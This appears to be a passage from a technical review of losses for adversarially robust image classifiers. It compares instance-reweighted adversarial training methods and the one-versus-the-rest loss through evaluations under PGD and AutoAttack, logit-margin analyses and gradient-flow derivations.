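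The most recent version learns the code from data. In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) pre-train a network to give similar codewords to two altered copies of the same image, with a penalty on classifiers that give similar answers. Each class then gets the average codeword of its images. Their most robust variant fixes the learned code and trains a new network on it from scratch, reaching 84.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14.5% under PGD. Another variant, which keeps updating the code during training, reached 90.3% clean accuracy but only 3.2% under PGD. On traffic signs, the fixed code cut clean accuracy from 92% to 58%.

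| Code | Attack on CIFAR-10 | Budget | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Swami, 32 bits | PGD through the full decoder | 0.031 | 57.4 |
| Same defence, attacked by Tramèr and colleagues | PGD with margin loss on raw outputs, nine targets, five starts | 0.031 | < 5 |
| Song and colleagues, 30 bits | PGD with hinge loss | 0.04 | 71.6 |
| Same defence | PGD, 200 steps | 0.03 | 59.6 |
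| Philippon and Gagné, 16 bits | Strongest of several untargeted PGD variants | 0.031 | 26.4 |
| Chou and Chen, fixed learned code | PGD | not stated | 14.5 |

None of these comparisons uses AutoAttack. Chou and Chen tested only with PGD and the one-step fast gradient sign method, five years after the two re-evaluations had shown that such tests reveal little about codes. Even if the figures of 26.4% and 14.5% are accurate, they are well below the 44.0% that standard adversarial training with cross-entropy kept under the full AutoAttack ensemble.

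## Cross-entropy weighted toward hard examples

Replacing cross-entropy with fixed targets gave poor results. A more cautious approach keeps cross-entropy and adversarial training (AT) and changes only how much each training image contributes to the loss. GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and EWAT, four standard baselines, put extra weight on hard images, roughly those close to the decision boundary. MMA similarly leaves images beyond a distance threshold out of its margin term. GAIRAT and MAIL, which use the most unequal weights, are more robust than AT under PGD but far less robust under AutoAttack.

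### Limited capacity

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue for unequal weights in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. A large network can fit an ordinary set of training images completely, but in adversarial training it can't. After 100 passes through CIFAR-10, even networks larger than ResNet-18 had not reached zero error on perturbed training images, and adding parameters reduced the error only modestly. With a larger perturbation budget of 16/255, the networks had trouble fitting even the unperturbed training images. This is probably because the network has to give the right answer throughout a region around each image, not just at one point. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that if capacity is scarce, training should devote it to the images that determine where the boundary runs.

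Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also argue that a shortage of hard training images causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it still rises on training images. As AT proceeds, more and more training images become "guarded", meaning that PGD has trouble turning them into errors, and their share jumps when the learning rate first drops. The few "attackable" images that remain then have little influence on the updates. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the capacity argument, because a network that lacks capacity underfits its training images.

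Cross-entropy already gives hard images more weight, since its gradient with respect to the logits grows with $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the true class. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that adversarial training weakens this effect. The attack raises the loss on every image and the network learns to keep it down, so the size of the loss becomes a less reliable guide to which images matter. They therefore want a separate measure of how close each image is to the decision boundary.

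### GAIRAT and MAIL

GAIRAT, named after the title of their paper, counts PGD steps. If the attack needs $\kappa$ of its $K$ steps to cause an error, the image gets the weight

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\Big).$$

The count is 0 if the network misclassifies the unperturbed image and $K$ if the image withstands the attack. Training multiplies each image's cross-entropy by the image's weight divided by the sum of the weights in the batch. All weights are equal for an initial period, because the boundary of a barely trained network is a poor guide to which images are hard.

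The constant $\lambda$ determines how many images keep a high weight. Kanai and colleagues tested GAIRAT with $\lambda = 3$ and ten PGD steps. The weight is then 0.98 for an image that is first misclassified after six steps, 0.5 for one that takes eight, and 0.018 for one that withstands all ten. An image misclassified from the start therefore has about 56 times the weight of one that withstands the attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda = 0$ in their main experiment, and the ratio is then about 22,000.

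Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, object that a step count is a crude measure. If the attack is limited to ten steps, an image that would be misclassified at the eleventh gets the same weight as one far from the boundary. The count also depends on the path the attack takes. In one of their examples, PGD stalled at about the 14th step and had still not succeeded after 50, so GAIRAT would have treated the image as safe, but a version of PGD with momentum and a better step size succeeded at the 15th.

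Their own method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), uses the probability margin of the perturbed image, which varies continuously from −1 to 1:

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y - \max_{k \neq y} p_k, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - \beta)}}.$$

The weight is one half at $\mathrm{PM} = \beta$, and $\gamma$ determines how steeply it falls there. Wang and colleagues prefer probabilities to unnormalised scores because typical distances between scores can differ from class to class.

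With $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$, MAIL gives an image with a probability margin of 0.1 a weight of $1/(1 + e^{-4}) = 0.982$ and an image with a margin of 0.9 a weight of $1/(1 + e^{4}) = 0.018$, so the harder image counts about 55 times as much. Cross-entropy already has larger gradients on harder images. If a single other class holds the rest of the probability, $p_y$ is 0.55 for the hard image and 0.95 for the easy one, so their residuals $1 - p_y$ are 0.45 and 0.05. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore pushes up the true class's logit nine times as strongly for the hard image, and MAIL raises this to about 490 times.

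Kanai and colleagues used these settings, with the loss function from MAIL's original code. Wang and colleagues give the bias as −0.5 in their paper, which would make the weights differ by a factor of about 3,000 under the printed formula. The negative sign is probably a matter of notation.

### MART and EWAT

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), which Yisen Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, treats images that the network misclassifies as the important ones. For an image $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$, the loss is

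$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda \big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \parallel p(x')\big).$$

The first two terms form a boosted cross-entropy. The added logarithm penalises the most probable wrong class and should widen the gap between it and the true class. With probabilities of 0.705 for cat (the true class), 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for truck, cross-entropy is 0.349 and the added term is 0.300, so the loss nearly doubles. The last term is the divergence from TRADES, weighted by one minus the probability the network gives the true class on the clean image. If that probability is 0.95, the factor in front of the divergence is $0.05\lambda$, and if it is 0.3, the factor is $0.7\lambda$, or 14 times as large. The boosted cross-entropy applies in full to every image.

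EWAT (entropy-weighted adversarial training), by Kim and colleagues (2021), multiplies the cross-entropy of each perturbed image by

$$1 + \frac{H}{\bar{H}}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $\bar H$ is the average of $H$ over the batch. The entropy $H$ is highest when all classes have the same probability and zero when one class has all of it. Kim and colleagues had noticed that GAIRAT and MART produce outputs with high entropy, and they took this to be the cause of their weakness under strong attacks. Extra weight on high-entropy images should make the network more decisive there.

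The cat image above has an entropy of 0.71. An image with logits three times as large would have an entropy of 0.19. In a batch of only these two images, the weights would be 2.58 and 1.42, a ratio of less than two. Because of the constant 1, even the easiest image gets at least half the average weight. Entropy also ignores the label, so an image that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class has low entropy and gets little extra weight from EWAT, whereas MAIL gives it almost the maximum.

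### Results under PGD and AutoAttack

Kanai and colleagues trained all four methods on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, using the loss functions from the original code for GAIRAT, MAIL and MART. The table shows accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255. The PGD attacks and the gradient-free SPSA attack ran for 100 steps.

| Method | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack | PGD, margin loss | SPSA |
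|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 81.6 | 52.5 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| GAIRAT | 78.7 | 62.0 | 37.7 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| MAIL | 79.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 | 42.1 | 49.1 |
| MART | 78.3 | 54.0 | 46.9 | 48.7 | 54.2 |
| EWAT | 82.8 | 52.3 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 56.8 |

GAIRAT leads AT by 9.5 points under PGD but trails it by 10.3 under AutoAttack. MAIL also leads AT under PGD, by a smaller margin, and trails it under AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, MART trails AT by about a point, and EWAT matches AT.

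The original claims for GAIRAT were based on PGD attacks. On a WideResNet (WRN-32-10), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported 57.8% robust accuracy after 20 steps, compared with 52.0% for AT, with clean accuracy about one point lower. Five random restarts of 40 steps each reduced the robust figures to 55.6% and 51.3%. Restarts had a larger effect on a version of GAIRAT built on TRADES, cutting its lead over plain TRADES from 6.9 points to 2.4, which was already a sign that the simpler attack was missing adversarial examples.

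Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention that accuracy fell to around 40% under the attack of Carlini and Wagner, for both AT and GAIRAT, and argue that training against one attack can't be expected to protect against all others. But a robust network has to withstand every perturbation in the threat model, whichever algorithm finds it. AT was also less affected than GAIRAT in later comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured 51.6% accuracy for AT under this type of attack and 39.9% for GAIRAT.

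The GAIRAT paper contains one AutoAttack result, 59.6%, compared with 59.5% for the method it builds on. That network was trained on 500,000 additional unlabelled images, and its loss also included adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the weights alone. Hitaj and colleagues therefore retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 without extra data for their logit scaling test. Its accuracy in that test was ten points below the published PGD figure and seven points below the one with restarts. They did not run AutoAttack but suspected that GAIRAT would do badly under it.

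In its own paper, MAIL does better than AT under PGD but slightly worse under AutoAttack. On ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues reported 55.3% accuracy for MAIL under PGD and 44.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.9% and 44.9% for AT. On the WideResNet, MAIL was 9.4 points ahead of AT under PGD and 1.4 points behind it under AutoAttack. Their description of MAIL's performance as state of the art was true only of the PGD attacks and of a variant built on TRADES. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) also reports that both GAIRAT and MAIL do better than AT under PGD but much worse under AutoAttack.

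### What the weights do to the logit margins

To find the cause, Kanai and colleagues plotted the logit margins of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, perturbed by PGD, at the end of training. The histogram for AT has two peaks, one at large margins and one near zero, where a small change flips the prediction. The histograms for GAIRAT and MAIL each have a single sharp peak near zero. The easy images have lost their large margins, and the hard images have not gained large ones. The average margin was 3.66 for AT, 0.26 for GAIRAT and 0.03 for MAIL.

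MAIL's weights make this outcome plausible. If a single other class holds all the remaining probability, a probability margin of 0.5 means probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which is a logit margin of only 1.1. Above this margin, the image's weight drops quickly, so the loss does little to widen the margin further. Updates for harder images change the same parameters and can narrow it. The weight recovers only once the margin is small, so an image that was safe under AT can drift back towards the boundary.

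If the capacity argument is right, hard images should benefit from the capacity that easy ones give up, but the histograms show no sign of this. The histograms don't track individual images, so some hard ones may have improved while others got worse. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also found that GAIRAT made more errors than AT on perturbed training images. They welcomed this as a reduction in overfitting, but it could equally mean that the freed capacity went unused. Kanai and colleagues blame weighted cross-entropy itself. They prove for a simplified problem that weighted cross-entropy with any fixed weight eventually widens margins less than a one-versus-the-rest loss does.

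Kanai and colleagues found that the steepest logit had a larger gradient in GAIRAT and MAIL than in AT, so the small logit margins are not just a harmless result of the logits shrinking in scale. An attacker can change the prediction with a smaller perturbation.

### Why PGD missed the weakness

GAIRAT had the smallest cross-entropy gradient with respect to the image, and MAIL had the second smallest. Kanai and colleagues attribute the two methods' good PGD scores to these small gradients. That can't be the whole explanation, because the size of a gradient doesn't affect PGD unless the gradient rounds to zero.

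The direction of the gradient is probably more important. When the classes have similar probabilities, cross-entropy spreads the attack over several wrong classes, and the gradients of their logits can largely cancel. Their sum is then small even though each gradient is large, and following it may not raise any one wrong class's logit above the true class's.

The other attacks in the table fit this account. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss, which promotes only the closest rival class, lowers GAIRAT's accuracy from 62.0% to 40.0% but AT's by only 2.5 points. The full AutoAttack lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by only another 2.3 points. SPSA gives further evidence of gradient masking. GAIRAT scores 14.6 points lower under SPSA than under PGD, and MAIL 5.9 points lower, whereas AT scores higher.

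### Entropy or margin

Kim and colleagues' explanation that the entropy is high overlaps with this one. When the classes have similar logits, the margin is small and the entropy is high, so under both explanations we would expect GAIRAT and MAIL to have trouble. Kanai and colleagues prefer the margin because the network's decision depends on it directly. Entropy is also flawed because a network can reduce it by scaling up its logits, as in the cat example, without changing any prediction. The logit margin also depends on scale, but comparing it with the gradients corrects for that.

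The average margins only partly support Kanai and colleagues. Each cell below gives the average logit margin on perturbed training images, then the percentage accuracy on test images under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | AT | GAIRAT | MAIL | MART | EWAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 3.66 / 48.0 | 0.26 / 37.7 | 0.03 / 39.6 | 3.46 / 46.9 | 2.25 / 48.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 6.96 / 51.9 | 0.72 / 41.8 | 0.20 / 43.3 | 5.65 / 50.4 | 5.69 / 51.6 |
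| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 2.41 / 23.7 | 0.68 / 19.8 | −0.68 / 16.7 | 1.76 / 23.9 | 1.36 / 23.5 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 7.55 / 45.6 | 3.91 / 37.6 | 1.17 / 41.2 | 8.08 / 46.9 | 9.32 / 47.6 |

GAIRAT and MAIL have by far the smallest margins and the lowest robust accuracy on every dataset. Among the other methods, margins and robust accuracy are only loosely related. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, EWAT's average margin is well below AT's, yet the two are equally robust. MAIL has smaller margins than GAIRAT throughout but is more robust in three of the four settings. The two-peak pattern isn't universal either. On SVHN, AT has two peaks halfway through training but only one at the end.

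*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* explains the failure of GAIRAT and MAIL more simply, arguing that they give too little weight to the easier images. Its own weighting function is more balanced, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 9.6 points higher than GAIRAT's on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10. GAIRAT trails AT by a similar margin, ten points, on the same architecture in the table above, so most of the gain may come from recovering the accuracy that GAIRAT loses relative to AT.

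### Where weighting does help

On SVHN, EWAT beats AT by 2.0 points under AutoAttack and MART beats it by 1.3. Part of EWAT's gain may come from its training schedule, since Kanai and colleagues lowered its learning rate earlier than for the other methods after finding that this worked better. On CIFAR-100, MART's lead of 0.2 points is within the variation between runs, as is EWAT's lead on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network. MART looks better against perturbations larger than those used in training. At 16/255 it is more accurate than AT in all four settings (9.4% to 7.5% on CIFAR-100, for example), although its clean accuracy is lower in each.

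Whether MART is more robust than AT can depend on the training recipe. Wang and colleagues found MART 3.5 points more robust under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, while Kanai and colleagues found it 1.1 points less robust with a similar network. Most of the disagreement comes from AT, whose robust accuracy was 44.9% in the first paper and 48.0% in the second, while MART's differed by only 1.5 points. An undertrained baseline could therefore make a weighted loss look better than it is.

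The best result for margin-based weights comes from the TRADES variant of MAIL, which raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.1% to 50.6% on ResNet-18 and from 53.4% to 53.9% on the WideResNet, but lowered clean accuracy by just over two points on each. It applies the weights only to the divergence between clean and perturbed outputs and leaves the cross-entropy on clean images unweighted. Its settings, $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 0$, also make the weights vary much less, so an image with a probability margin of 0.1 gets about three times the weight of one with a margin of 0.9, instead of 55 times.

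## The one-versus-the-rest loss and the logits it produces

Weighting changes how much each training image counts but still uses cross-entropy as the loss on each image. Kanai and colleagues instead replace cross-entropy on the hard images with the one-versus-the-rest loss (OVR), which they expect to produce larger logit margins than weighting can. Researchers have long used OVR, also called the one-vs-all loss or binary cross-entropy, to build multiclass classifiers from binary ones.

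### One yes-or-no classifier per class

OVR treats the $K$ logits as the outputs of $K$ binary classifiers that share one network. Classifier $k$ estimates whether the image belongs to class $k$, and the logistic function converts its logit into a probability of "yes":

$$\sigma(z_k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}.$$

A logit of zero means a probability of one half. The loss for an image adds up $K$ binary losses, $-\log \sigma(z_y)$ for the true class and $-\log(1 - \sigma(z_k))$ for each wrong one:

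$$\mathrm{OVR}(z, y) = \log(1 + e^{-z_y}) + \sum_{k \neq y} \log(1 + e^{z_k}) = -z_y + \sum_k \log(1 + e^{z_k}).$$

The second form uses the identity $\log(1 + e^{-z}) = -z + \log(1 + e^{z})$. Other functions could replace the logistic one. Kanai and colleagues tried $e^{-z}$, which also makes the loss consistent (minimising it with unlimited data minimises the error rate), but found it numerically unstable.

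The network still predicts the class with the largest logit, so the logit margin keeps its meaning. As an error-correcting output code, OVR uses the identity matrix, which can't correct a single wrong bit. Any gain in robustness must come from how the loss shapes the logits during training.

The gradient with respect to each logit looks like that of cross-entropy, with $\sigma(z_k)$ in place of the softmax probability $p_k$:

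$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{OVR}}{\partial z_k} = \sigma(z_k) - \mathbf{1}[k = y].$$

For the cat image with logits of 2, 1 and −1, the two losses give quite different gradients:

| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Softmax probability | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Logistic probability | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Gradient of cross-entropy | −0.295 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
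| Gradient of OVR | −0.119 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

With cross-entropy, every gradient depends on all three logits, so raising the dog logit strengthens the push on the cat logit. With OVR, each gradient depends only on its own logit, so raising the dog logit changes only the gradient for dog. The cross-entropy gradients also add up to zero, whereas the OVR gradients add up to 0.881 in this example, so gradient descent on OVR lowers the average logit as well as widening the gaps. OVR is also less selective, pushing the dog logit down 2.7 times as hard as the truck logit, compared with about seven times for cross-entropy.

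### The level of the logits

Adding 5 to all three logits leaves cross-entropy unchanged but raises OVR from 1.75 to 10.02, because the dog and truck classifiers now both give a confident "yes". Subtracting 1.5 instead lowers OVR to 1.03. The derivative of OVR with respect to a common shift is $\sum_k \sigma(z_k) - 1$, so the best shift makes the "yes" probabilities add up to one. Softmax guarantees this sum for every image, whereas OVR only encourages it.

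Tripling the original logits lowers cross-entropy but raises OVR from 1.75 to 3.10, because the dog logit is positive when it should be negative. If the true logit is positive and all the others are negative, tripling them reduces OVR as well. After the shift by −1.5, for example, OVR falls from 1.03 to 0.40. OVR is therefore still open to the objection that a network can enlarge its logit margins by scaling alone.

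*BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) describes cross-entropy as concerned with relative scores and OVR with absolute ones. Cross-entropy requires the true class to score higher than the others on the same image, whereas OVR requires the true class to score above zero and the others below zero on every image. All images therefore share one threshold under OVR, which makes the last layer's biases matter more. In networks trained on the MNIST digits with cross-entropy and no weight decay on the biases, the biases ended up almost where they had started. With OVR, the final biases lay between the scores of the true classes and those of the wrong ones, whatever their starting values.

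The shared threshold does not seem to reduce accuracy in ordinary training. Li and colleagues compared the two losses in twelve pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, and OVR was less accurate in only two. On ImageNet, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with OVR gave 77.1% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for cross-entropy. On a stricter measure, which requires a single threshold to separate right from wrong scores across images, OVR reached 66.9% and cross-entropy 34.5%.

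Absolute scores also let a classifier reject an image. Softmax probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, even for an image that shows none of them, whereas $K$ binary classifiers can all give a low probability. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) used OVR for this reason in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*. On CIFAR images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, OVR was about as accurate as softmax, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. These corruptions are not chosen to fool the network, so the result is not evidence of adversarial robustness.

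### OVR is always larger than cross-entropy

Both losses contain the term $-z_y$, which cancels in their difference:

$$\mathrm{OVR} - \mathrm{CE} = \log \prod_k (1 + e^{z_k}) - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Multiplying out the product gives 1, plus the sum of all $e^{z_k}$, plus products of two or more of these exponentials. Every term is positive, so the product is larger than the sum alone. The logarithm preserves the order, and therefore

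$$0 \le \mathrm{CE}(z, y) < \mathrm{OVR}(z, y).$$

Kanai and colleagues state the second inequality as "less than or equal", but it is strict for finite logits. The two losses approach each other only when the true logit goes to infinity and all the others go to minus infinity, in which case both tend to zero.

For the cat image, the product is 42.7 and the sum is 10.5. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.40, which is the difference between 1.75 and 0.35. When all ten logits are zero, OVR is $10 \log 2 = 6.93$ and cross-entropy is $\log 10 = 2.30$.

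Kanai and colleagues expect OVR to penalise small margins more strongly because it is larger than cross-entropy. The inequality alone doesn't support this, because training follows the gradient of the loss, not its value. On the cat image, OVR is five times as large as cross-entropy, but its gradient with respect to the cat logit is less than half as large. Their stronger argument is about how the margin grows during training.

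### How fast the margin grows

To isolate the effect of the loss, Kanai and colleagues leave out the network and the image and assume that training can move the logits directly. All logits start at zero and follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -w \nabla_z L(z, y),$$

where $w$ is the weight of the image and $t$ is the training time.

For OVR, each logit has its own equation. The true logit follows

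$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = w\big(1 - \sigma(z_y)\big) = \frac{w}{1 + e^{z_y}}.$$

Multiplying by $1 + e^{z_y}$ and integrating gives $z_y + e^{z_y} = wt + 1$, where the constant follows from $z_y = 0$ at $t = 0$. The wrong logits obey the same equation with the sign reversed, so each equals $-z_y$ at all times. Writing $z$ for the true logit, we get the margin

$$m_{\mathrm{OVR}} = 2z, \qquad z + e^{z} = wt + 1.$$

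For cross-entropy, the $K - 1$ wrong logits start equal and stay equal, so the true class has the probability $p_y = 1 / (1 + (K-1)e^{-m})$. The true logit rises at the rate $w(1 - p_y)$, and each wrong logit falls at $1/(K-1)$ of that rate. Adding the two rates gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = w(1 - p_y)\frac{K}{K-1} = \frac{wK}{K - 1 + e^{m}},$$

and integrating as before gives

$$(K-1)\,m_{\mathrm{CE}} + e^{m_{\mathrm{CE}}} = Kwt + 1.$$

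After a long time, the exponentials dominate both equations, and the margins are roughly $2\log(wt)$ for OVR and $\log(Kwt)$ for cross-entropy. The weight $w$ multiplies $t$ inside the logarithm, so it only adds a constant to the margin. The ratio of the OVR margin to the cross-entropy margin therefore tends to 2 for any fixed weights, even if the two losses have different ones.

The factor of 2 arises because OVR penalizes the true logit and the other logits separately. At a margin of 10 with ten classes, the true logit under OVR is only 5, so the true class's classifier still has an error of 0.0067. Cross-entropy responds to the whole gap of 10, so its error, $1 - p_y$, is only 0.0004, and OVR pushes the true logit up 16 times as hard.

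### How slow the limit is

The ratio approaches 2 extremely slowly. With $w = 1$, the equations give these margins:

| Time $t$ | OVR | Cross-entropy, $K = 10$ | Ratio | Cross-entropy, $K = 100$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.05 | 6.0 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 9.14 | 6.85 | 1.33 | 9.12 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 11.5 | 1.60 | 13.8 | 1.33 |

The ratio is roughly $2\log t / (\log t + \log K)$, so it reaches 1.9 only at about $t = K^{19}$, which is $10^{19}$ for ten classes.

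Both margins start growing at the rate $w$, but with more than four classes the growth under OVR slows sooner, so the cross-entropy margin is larger until about $t = 7$ with ten classes and $t = 98$ with a hundred. The cross-entropy margin increases with the number of classes, while the OVR margin does not depend on it because each binary classifier is updated independently.

Weights can also matter a great deal before the limit. By the approximate formulas, cross-entropy matches OVR at time $t$ if its weight is about $t/K$. With ten classes at $t = 100$, a weight of 10 gives cross-entropy a margin of 9.20, compared with 9.14 for unweighted OVR. At $t = 10{,}000$ the required weight is about 1,000. The theorem shows that cross-entropy with any fixed weight eventually falls behind OVR, but that may take longer than any training run, so the theorem does not rule out weighting as a practical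 way to increase margins.

The factor of 2 is not unique to OVR either. If we halve the logits inside cross-entropy and then let them move freely, the original logits also end up with twice the usual margin in the limit. With ten classes at $t = 100$, this change alone gives a margin of 10.6, which is more than OVR gives. Larger logits could produce such a gain without moving the decision boundary.

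### Margins in adversarial training

Kanai and colleagues also trained real networks adversarially with each loss and compared the average logit margins on the training images at the last epoch. Margins were larger with OVR in every setting, by factors of 1.56 to 1.87. They conclude that the simple problem is precise enough to explain the difference.

That agreement is weaker than it looks because the networks are far from the limit. To get the model's prediction for realistic margins, we can find the time at which its cross-entropy margin reaches the average that Kanai and colleagues report for standard adversarial training (AT), then compute the OVR margin at that time.

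| Dataset and network | Average margin with AT | Ratio in the model | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 3.66 | 1.0 | 1.87 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 6.96 | 1.3 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 2.41 | 0.8 | 1.56 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 7.55 | 1.4 | 1.76 |

In every case the measured ratio is well above what the model gives at that margin. The calculation is rough because the average mixes images with very different margins, including misclassified ones, which the model doesn't cover. For the CIFAR-10 ratios, Kanai and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.05 with both losses, while the cross-entropy runs that produced the average margins used 0.1. But uneven margins alone would not explain the difference. If half the images had a margin of 7 and the other half had a margin of zero, the average would be close to that of the first row, and the model's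 ratio would be 1.35.

As the model predicts for a hundred classes, the average margin on CIFAR-100 was larger with cross-entropy than with OVR early in training and smaller later. But the model also predicts that OVR margins don't depend on the number of classes, and they were smaller on CIFAR-100 than on the other two datasets. Kanai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the dataset. So OVR does produce larger logit margins in adversarial training, but something other than the approach to the limit must account for much of the difference.

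### What the model leaves out

In a real network, logits can't move freely. All images share the same weights, so an update that widens one image's margin can narrow another's. The attack also searches for a new perturbation at every training step and reduces the margin gained from the last update.

Weight decay keeps margins from growing forever because it penalises large weights. Li and colleagues study this case in a model where the last-layer features can move freely, all classes have the same number of images, and the feature space has enough dimensions. They prove that the minima of OVR and cross-entropy then have the same geometry, in which all features of a class coincide and the classes are as far apart in direction as possible. The scores at these minima are finite, but their scale and the biases can differ between the two losses. In Li and colleagues' MNIST experiments with cross-entropy,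 the true class settled at a score of about 5.6 and the wrong classes at about −0.6.

The model also has no input, so we can't use it to check whether the logits become steeper too, which would cancel the benefit of larger margins. Kanai and colleagues found that the gradient norms of their switching method, SOVR, did not differ significantly from those of AT. This suggests that SOVR's larger margins are not just a change of scale. However, SOVR applies OVR to only some of the images, so the finding may not hold for networks trained with OVR alone.

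The model covers a single image, so it doesn't show the imbalance between "yes" and "no" labels. In a balanced dataset, each classifier has $K - 1$ negative images for every positive one. If all logits start at zero, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to lower them all until each "yes" probability is about $1/K$. For a hundred classes, this reduces the loss from 69.3 to 5.6 without distinguishing between any two images. At that point the gradients of OVR and cross-entropy are identical, $-(1 - 1/K)$ for the true class and $1/K$ for each wrong one. Much of the initial difference between the losses therefore comes from the overall level of the logits, not from margins.

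Most of the negatives are also easy. Saito and Saenko (2021), in *OVANet*, encountered this problem when they used one-vs-all classifiers to recognise objects in a new set of images and reject those of unknown classes. They give the example of a cat, a dog and a turtle. To find a useful boundary around the cats, the classifier has to learn from the dogs, but frequent turtles can pull the boundary out to a point halfway between cats and turtles. Their solution keeps only the hardest negative for each image:

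$$-\log \sigma_y + \max_{k \neq y}\big[-\log(1 - \sigma_k)\big],$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the probability that the image belongs to class $k$. Padhy and colleagues also had difficulty with many classes. A variant of OVR whose logits are distances to class centres worked well on CIFAR but was hard to train from scratch on ImageNet.

Keeping only the hardest negative, the wrong class with the highest logit, would bring the loss closer to the logit margin, which also ignores the other wrong classes. Kanai and colleagues decide against this because the hardest negative need not be the class whose logit rises fastest under attack. They report that the gradient of cross-entropy towards the hardest negative is smaller than that towards a random class. This evidence is indirect, since cross-entropy gradients depend on the probabilities as well as the slopes of the logits. The concern is still sound,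 because an attack may end at a class that ranked third or fourth on the clean image, and OVR will already have pushed that class's logit down during training.

### Logistic outputs without adversarial training

Some researchers have suspected that softmax itself makes networks vulnerable, because lowering the probability of one class necessarily raises that of another. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), a different group from Li, Xiao and Shen, tested this on MNIST in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They trained two otherwise identical fully connected networks, one with softmax and cross-entropy and the other with logistic outputs and OVR. They attacked both with the fast gradient sign method, a weak single-step attack, so that differences would remain visible.

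The network with logistic outputs was less confident on the altered images. Its accuracy fell more slowly at first, but beyond a perturbation of about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, it fell below the softmax network's and came close to zero. Li and colleagues explain this reversal by describing two phases of attack. A weak attack mainly lowers the probability of the true class, and softmax speeds this up by raising the probabilities of the other classes. A strong attack then raises the probability of a wrong class, which is easier with logistic outputs because the other classes don't have to lose probability.

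The early advantage may also come from the loss used in the attack. If that was the training loss, the OVR gradient would have spread each step over more wrong classes than the cross-entropy gradient does, making a single step less effective. An attack on the logit margin would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one. Even at face value, the result does not support using softmax removal as a defence.

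Le (2019), in *Robust Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Fuzzy Logic*, switched to logistic outputs in a network that already had several unusual components, such as units with curved boundaries. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3, the switch raised accuracy from 2% to 16% under five steps of an iterative gradient attack and from 35% to 42% under the gradient-free SPSA attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the iterative attack rose only from 0% to 1%. Le calls the effect on robustness mixed. The gain on MNIST may not apply to ordinary networks, which lack the other components. An iterative attack with only five steps is also a weak test of robustness.

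Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, dropped softmax to extend their malware detection method to image classification with many classes. Attackers often add harmless content to a malicious file, but if all the weights in the network are non-negative, added content can't lower the malware score. With images, they wanted to force an attacker to remove evidence of a cat instead of just adding evidence of something else.

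Softmax would defeat this purpose because its probabilities don't change when the same amount is added to every logit. One can therefore add the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer to make them all non-negative, so the constraint on that layer doesn't restrict the probabilities the network can produce. Logistic outputs depend on the absolute level of each logit, so the constraint has an effect. Fleshman and colleagues first trained ordinary softmax networks and then retrained them with logistic outputs and non-negative weights in the final layers. This reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 92.3% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.2% to 71.7% on CIFAR-100.

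Dividing each logistic output by the sum of all of them gives class probabilities. On an image of a cat, an attacker who raises another class's output to its maximum of 1 while the cat output stays at 1 gives that class a probability of at most 50%. To reach 99%, the attacker has to push the cat output down to about 0.01. On CIFAR-10, no targeted attacks succeeded when they had to reach a probability of at least 30%, and on CIFAR-100 none succeeded when they had to reach at least 2%.

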